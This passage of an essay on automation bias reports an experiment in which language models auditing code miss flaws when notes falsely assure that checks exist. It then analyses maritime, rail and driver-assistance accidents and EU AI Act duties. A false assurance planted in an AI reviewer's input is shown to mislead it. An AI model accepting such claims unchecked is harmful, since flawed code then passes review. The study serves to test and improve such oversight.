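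True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in the two configurations tested. The model deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of flaws with true notes but 64 per cent with false assurances about the same operations. Contrary to their intended effect, false alarms increased the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared, from 67 per cent with true notes to 79 per cent, apparently because the alarm led it to search for the check and find it. In its answers, it disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances.

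Some models call nearly everything flawed, and a false alarm can't push them any further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

*A* = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true notes)].

The first bracket uses the flawed functions and the second uses the repaired ones. A positive *A* means that false assurances had a larger effect than false alarms. Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing the results of four configurations, then wrote down their prediction before testing seven new models. The new models averaged 0.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and six of the seven had a positive score. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called most functions flawed regardless of the notes.

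The study also tested whether the models were unable to detect the errors or did not check for them. When asked in a separate step to check each claim, deepseek-chat refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. It could evidently detect most false assurances but usually didn't when its task was to judge the whole function. The gap between the two kinds of error was wider when Liu and Gao counted functions instead of claims. In 57 pairs, the model refuted every false assurance for 36 functions and every false alarm for 48. This may be partly because it is harder to establish that a check is absent than to find one that is there.

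Several of the human findings have counterparts here. Skitka's students didn't favour the computer when they could see both sources, and deepseek-chat was usually right when its only task was to compare a claim with the code. Printing the contradicting line right beside a false assurance made no difference, much as people missed failures on gauges in plain view. Instructions were unreliable too. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64 to 82 per cent on the first set of functions, but only from 38 to 45 per cent on new ones, a change small enough to be due to chance.

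It worked better to check the notes separately, with one call to the model checking them and a second judging the code with the refuted claims marked. In a test on 300 new pairs, with the hypothesis fixed in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54 to 66 per cent when the notes gave false assurances and did not reduce it when the notes were true. The gain for a second model, qwen-plus, was half as large and could have been chance. Liu and Gao also had the models decide before seeing the notes, a method borrowed from research on people. This made true notes somewhat more useful but did little against false assurances.

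The parallel with omission errors is weaker. True notes about parts of the code other than the faulty operation did not change overall accuracy, whereas an aid's failure to flag events led students to miss many of them. However, a small preliminary experiment suggests a closer parallel. When Liu and Gao presented the notes as a checklist, deepseek-chat judged five or six of 30 pairs correctly instead of 11, because it called more functions safe after working through the list.

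Liu and Gao describe the models' problem as a failure to look, and compare it with the way a person's attention shifts once an aid seems to have done the work. They add that their study does not demonstrate this mechanism, but the comparison describes the behaviour well. In their answers, the models tend to stop looking after a claim that a check is present and to start looking after a claim that it is missing, as a person might.

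The causes in the 2010 model apply much less well to language models. A language model does not tire during a shift. In these experiments it audited each function separately, so it could not become careless after a run of correct notes or suspicious after a bad one. It had no second task, except perhaps examining the other lines of code. Most language models do use an operation called "attention", but it weighs parts of the input against one another and is not directly related to where a pilot looks. The social explanations also need changing. A model does not fear blame for a missed flaw, but Liu and Gao suggest that training models to agree with users may make them accept statements that reduce the scope of a task.

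Similar errors can therefore have different causes, and a remedy that works for people needs to be tested separately on models. These tests are easier to run on models than on people. A pilot would remember an earlier attempt, but a researcher can give a model the same function twice, with one note changed, and the first attempt will not affect the second.

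## How investigators, courts and legislators divide the fault

After an accident, unlike in an experiment, someone has to reconstruct what the operator relied on and why. Investigators do this to find causes and recommend changes, while a jury in a damages case decides who pays. Legislators assign duties before accidents happen. None of them uses Parasuraman and Riley's categories, but we can sort their findings into misuse, abuse and neither. In the accidents below, the automation steered or braked as well as giving information, so the operators' main task was to monitor it.

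### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. None of the 1,509 people on board were injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), puts the ship's time off course at more than 34 hours, not the 24 that Lee and See gave.

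The ship's autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came apart at its connection. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. These estimates did not correct for wind and current, which pushed the ship west. A drift of half a knot, too slow for anyone on board to feel, produces a 17-mile error in 34 hours.

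The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, then showed "DR" and "SOL" in very small letters for the rest of the voyage. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, and the console's display looked the same as before.

The autopilot could not detect the change because two manufacturers had made different assumptions. Raytheon's receiver kept labelling its output as GPS data and set a separate flag to mark the data invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that flag. Its designers expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellites to send blank fields or stop sending.

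The autopilot also had an alarm for bad positions, which compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Let *s* be the ship's movement over a short interval as estimated from speed and heading, and *w* the extra movement caused by wind and current. The alarm normally compared

*s* + *w* with *s*.

After the cable came apart, the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading data. The alarm was then comparing two identical position estimates, so it stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

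The officers marked the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the captain required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated its error and gave no independent check on the automation. The ship also carried Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. Two officers testified that they had compared the two systems from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking them. The second officer said he treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, but he had little chance of noticing a GPS failure without comparing the two.

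On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare kept him from seeing the buoy, and he thought the GPS position made a sighting unnecessary. The echo probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. The second officer took over at eight o'clock. He never saw the next buoy, but when the captain asked, he said he had. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights that ships in the lanes could not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

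### Sorting the findings

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to respond to signs that the ship was off course. The table sorts these causes and the report's more detailed findings by the definitions used so far.

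| Finding | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officers did not cross-check GPS against Loran-C | Misuse | An independent source was working and easy to reach |
| Chief officer assumed that the radar echo was the expected buoy | Misuse | He let the GPS position replace a sighting |
| Second officer disregarded the missing buoy and the lookouts' reports | Misuse | He had contrary evidence and followed the display |
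| Second officer told the captain he had seen the buoy | Neither | This was a false report, though confidence in the GPS helped to prompt it |
| Depth alarm was still on its harbour setting | Neither | The crew made a mistake in setting up the equipment |
| Officers had no formal training on the system | Abuse | Managers did not establish whether they could handle its failures |
| Company rules did not require a comparison of position sources | Abuse | Managers left out the check that the automation made necessary |
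| Installer did not connect the GPS receiver to a loud alarm | Abuse | The remaining warning was easy to miss |
| Console looked the same in both modes | Abuse | Officers could not see the change from where they worked |
| Manufacturers handled invalid data differently | Neither, by itself | The mismatch was between two machines |
| Antenna cable lay where people walked | Neither | This exposed the equipment to damage |

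The case for misuse does not depend on hindsight, because using at least two independent sources was already traditional practice at sea. It was also cheap. The GPS and Loran-C receivers were both handy when an officer was working on the chart, which each did every hour. The GPS had worked well for about three and a half years. Suppose the ship spent 5,000 hours a year at sea and could expect one failure like this in that time. Hourly comparisons would still have been worthwhile if each cost less than

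$7,000,000 / 17,500 = $400,

even without counting the danger to the people on board.

The case that this was abuse is also strong. The cruise line told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not tell them how. The second officer had joined the company on 1 May and had three weeks of on-the-job training, with no exam, before he stood watch alone. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line did not buy any, and no international rule required it to. STN Atlas's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and said designers should then consider automating the supervision too.

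When satellite reception had failed before, the map on the display had jumped about and the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded. The officers came to expect a loud alarm whenever the GPS was unreliable, so they stopped looking for the small letters on the receiver. Wiener and Curry had described this in 1980 as an inversion of primary and backup, in which people begin to depend on a warning meant to back up their own checks. Abuse plausibly contributed to misuse in this case, because a loud alarm connected to the receiver would probably have alerted the officers within an hour or so of leaving port.

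That explanation works less well for the second officer's last two hours on watch. The lookouts told him what they had seen, so he did not need a better alarm. Perhaps the convincing map led him to discount their reports, as the NTSB thought. But he also lied to the captain about the buoy, and an officer willing to lie might have been careless even on a ship without automation.

*Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, an article in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, objects that the NTSB's probable-cause statement stresses automation and almost ignores basic seamanship. This is a fair criticism of the statement's emphasis but not of the whole report, which found that both officers had failed to follow good watchkeeping practice. RVS (2003), a computer-systems research group in Bielefeld, Germany, built a causal graph from about 100 facts, most taken directly from the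 NTSB report. It found two discrepancies with the probable-cause statement, concerning the incomplete standard for passing data between devices and the wrong setting of the depth alarm. At the normal setting of three metres, the alarm might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

### The collision at Shady Grove

On the Washington Metro in 1995, computers normally controlled each train's acceleration, speed and braking while an operator monitored them. For most of the system's 20 years, controllers had let operators drive by hand in bad weather. On 17 November, controllers received a notice to permit manual driving only in an emergency. Managers wanted to prevent flat spots on the trains' wheels, which some evidence linked to manual driving. They did not wait for tests that their engineers had begun to plan.

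The NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) found that the policy did not solve the problem. Metro staff reported 82 wheel flats in the six weeks before the change and 92 in the six weeks after it. Trains also slid past station platforms 14 times in the first 17 days of November (about 0.8 a day) and 49 times in the remaining 13 (about 3.8 a day), even though less rain fell in the second period. Other factors may have contributed, but investigators found no sign that managers had looked at the figures.

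On the night of 6 January 1996, snow made the rails slippery. A train bound for Shady Grove, at the end of the line, overran one platform by its full length and the next by one car. Because its front car was outside the station, the train did not receive the usual 59 mph limit for the next stretch, and the control system defaulted to 75 mph.

The train's operator noticed the higher limit almost at once and reported it. The controller told him to continue in automatic mode. About a minute later, the operator reported that the train was travelling at 75 mph. The controller then asked whether its speed had dropped, and he answered "35/35", the speeds that the system was then allowing and commanding. The train was still moving at more than 50 mph, but the controller took the answer to mean that it was slowing as it should. The train passed the platform and hit an empty train about 470 feet beyond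 it. The operator died, and his two passengers were uninjured.

The train could not have stopped in the distance available. At constant deceleration *a*, a train travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of

*v*² / (2*a*).

The designers had spaced trains on the assumption that they could slow by at least 1.65 mph per second. At that rate, a train stops from 75 mph in 2,500 feet. But the specification for the system that prevents wheels from sliding allowed a rate as low as 0.88 mph per second on very slippery rails, which lengthens the stopping distance to about 4,700 feet. The train had 2,822 feet to its stopping point and 3,422 feet to the parked train. From 59 mph, even the weaker braking would have stopped it in about 2,900 feet, slightly past its stopping point but well short of the parked train.

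Metro officials said they learned only after the accident that these two figures were incompatible. The mismatch was an engineering fault, not misuse or abuse. The parked train's position on the arrival track was also an engineering fault, although managers should have enforced their spoken instruction to keep that track clear.

The ban on manual driving was abuse because it took judgment away from the people on duty without regard for what they might need to do. It also ended the regular practice that kept operators competent at driving manually. This train's operator had started the job on 1 November, about two weeks before the ban. One controller testified that he had asked several times that evening for permission to let operators drive manually, and that his superintendent had refused. The superintendent did not remember the requests but said he would have refused them.

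Very little of this was misuse by the train's operator. Overreliance arguably requires a real opportunity to rely less, and he had only a small one. He was monitoring the speed and reported it twice. He could have used the emergency brake, and the person in charge of training told investigators that the operator should have stopped the train. But a controller had told him to continue, and said that overruling the automation would have meant putting "my job on the line". Neither the operator nor the controller knew that the brakes could not stop the train in time.

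The driver's superiors trusted the automation far more than he did. The superintendent said he had "100 percent confidence in the system". Because he was supervising the controllers that night, his refusal to allow manual driving could count as overreliance by an operator. When managers turn the same confidence into a rule for others, it is abuse. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB named failures by the Metro's management and board of directors but none by the driver.

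### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Courts divide fault differently from accident investigators, because a jury may have to assign each party a percentage of it. A federal jury in Florida did this in August 2025 for a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo in April 2019. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

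The jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that it awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. Tesla's bill was therefore

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million.

McGee misused Autopilot by relying on it too much if he looked away because he expected the car to deal with obstacles. If he would have reached for the phone in any car, this was ordinary carelessness. Tesla argued publicly that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, but he might still have expected the car to brake for an obstacle. His 67 per cent share of the fault does not show which explanation is right.

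The jury's finding against Tesla is closer to abuse. Tesla maintained that it never meant Autopilot to replace a driver's judgment and attention, but Hanson Bridgett notes that the company made bold claims when describing its features. A company that encourages drivers to trust a system, and then depends on them to keep watching the road, has to consider whether they will. The legal question was different, however, because a product can be legally defective for a fault unrelated to how people respond to it. The percentages also do not show which failings persuaded the jurors.

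The percentages also do not measure how much of the harm each party caused. Suppose McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and the manufacturer could have prevented it by making the car monitor his attention more strictly. Each could then have prevented all of the harm, but the jury's shares still have to add up to 100 per cent. We therefore cannot infer from the 33 per cent that better design would prevent a third of such crashes.

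Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that reliable expert evidence did not support it and that the theories of defective design failed as a matter of law. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla also argued that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom refused in a decision made public in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

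Tesla also says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. If the limit is based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. WLF (2026), an advocacy group that also supports Tesla's appeal, argues that the company's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The Chamber's objection bears more directly on abuse, because it raises the question of whether following common practice is enough to show due regard. Common practice is some evidence of it, but an entire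 industry can neglect the same problem.

### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The jury decided after the crash what Tesla should have done. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers (roughly, developers) to consider people's likely behaviour before selling a high-risk system. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is a deployer.

Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A doctor who screens children with an aid designed for adults may misuse it in this sense even if she checks every result herself.

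Overreliance can also fall under this definition, because the Act includes the provider's specified conditions of use in the intended purpose. Suppose the instructions for the invented hospital's X-ray aid require a doctor to read every image, but Peter skips the reading. His overreliance is outside the intended purpose, and it is reasonably foreseeable misuse if the maker could have expected some doctors to do the same. If the instructions allow doctors to rely on the marks alone, the same behaviour is within the intended purpose.

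Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must first remove or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must then add safeguards against the risks it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual is therefore not enough if a feasible design change would reduce the risk.

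A provider can be responsible for an operator's overreliance if it could have foreseen it. Peter still chooses not to look at the images, but if the provider could have expected this, it had a duty to consider what would make doctors look. The test is what a provider could reasonably foresee, so a company cannot escape the duty by not studying its users. After decades of experiments on overreliance, a provider would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem.

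Article 9 allows some risk to remain, provided that it is acceptable. A provider that has tested its design and made the feasible improvements may therefore comply with the Act even if some doctors still accept wrong advice. Who pays compensation after an accident depends mainly on laws other than the Act.

Article 14 deals with automation bias by name. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable those people to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, particularly when the system informs or recommends decisions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard it, and stop the system.

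Making people aware of automation bias may not achieve much by itself, since Skitka's training of students reduced only their commission errors. A provider could put a notice about it on the screen and see little change in behavior. The same article also demands effective oversight, which seems to require more than a notice, although regulators and courts will decide how much more.

Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At the second clinic, the manager's quota of 20 seconds per image would break these rules if the instructions called for a close reading of each one. The provider might share responsibility if it could have foreseen such quotas and did nothing about them. Its defence would be particularly weak if it had advertised the aid as a way to read 180 images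 an hour, because the Act's definition of intended purpose also covers uses described in promotional material.

These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws. It is not yet clear how strictly regulators will interpret foreseeable misuse.

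### What accident reports can show about causes

An accident report can show how a decision by designers or managers affected one operator. On the *Royal Majesty*, the history of the GPS alarm helps explain why officers stopped looking at the receiver. Such cases support the claim that abuse can make misuse more likely, but they cannot establish that abuse causes all misuse, and the second officer's conduct is evidence that it does not.

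Investigators can test a machine more easily than a person's choices. After the Shady Grove collision, they ran an identical train at 72 mph on wet rails, and it stopped 335 feet beyond the point of impact. They could not repeat the *Royal Majesty*'s voyage with a louder alarm and the same unsuspecting officers, so their reasonable conclusion that better design would probably have prevented the grounding rests on judgment.

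Collections of accidents are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but judging whether a factor makes accidents more likely also requires data on journeys that ended safely. In *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (2006), Thomas Sheridan and Eric Nadler reviewed 37 accidents in aviation, other transport and industry, and drew lessons about design, procedures, management and training. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine accidents, which found that inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 per cent of them and that poor human-factors design was a partial cause of a third. But if a third of all ships had equally poor designs, finding them in a third of accidents would not suggest that they made accidents more likely.

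Because they include only failures, accident reports can also give a false picture of how abuse and misuse are related. In this invented example, misuse occurs on half of all voyages whether or not there is abuse, so abuse does not cause it:

| | Voyages | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Neither abuse nor misuse | 10,000 | 1 |
| Abuse only | 10,000 | 10 |
| Misuse only | 10,000 | 10 |
| Both | 10,000 | 19 |

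Misuse is present in 19 of the 29 accidents with abuse (66 per cent) and in 10 of the 11 without it (91 per cent). The rate is higher without abuse because an accident usually needs some cause, and when abuse is absent, that cause is more likely to be misuse. The accident reports alone therefore don't show that abuse makes operators more careful.

Accident reports can also exaggerate the link between abuse and misuse. If accidents happened only when the two occurred together, every report would describe both. Abuse would seem always to lead to misuse, even if most operators working under the same conditions checked their equipment properly and had no accident.

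After a serious accident, investigators examine training records and design documents that nobody would have opened after an uneventful trip. They may find abuse more often after accidents simply because they look harder for it. A report on one voyage also seldom includes the actual and optimal rates of checking that Moray and Inagaki's standard requires.

Records of ordinary operations are better evidence than records of serious incidents alone. The Metro counted platform overruns throughout November 1995, so investigators could compare the periods before and after the ban on manual driving. To compare misuse in the same way, they would have needed records of how closely operators monitored their trains before and after the ban, but the Metro's cars had no event recorders.
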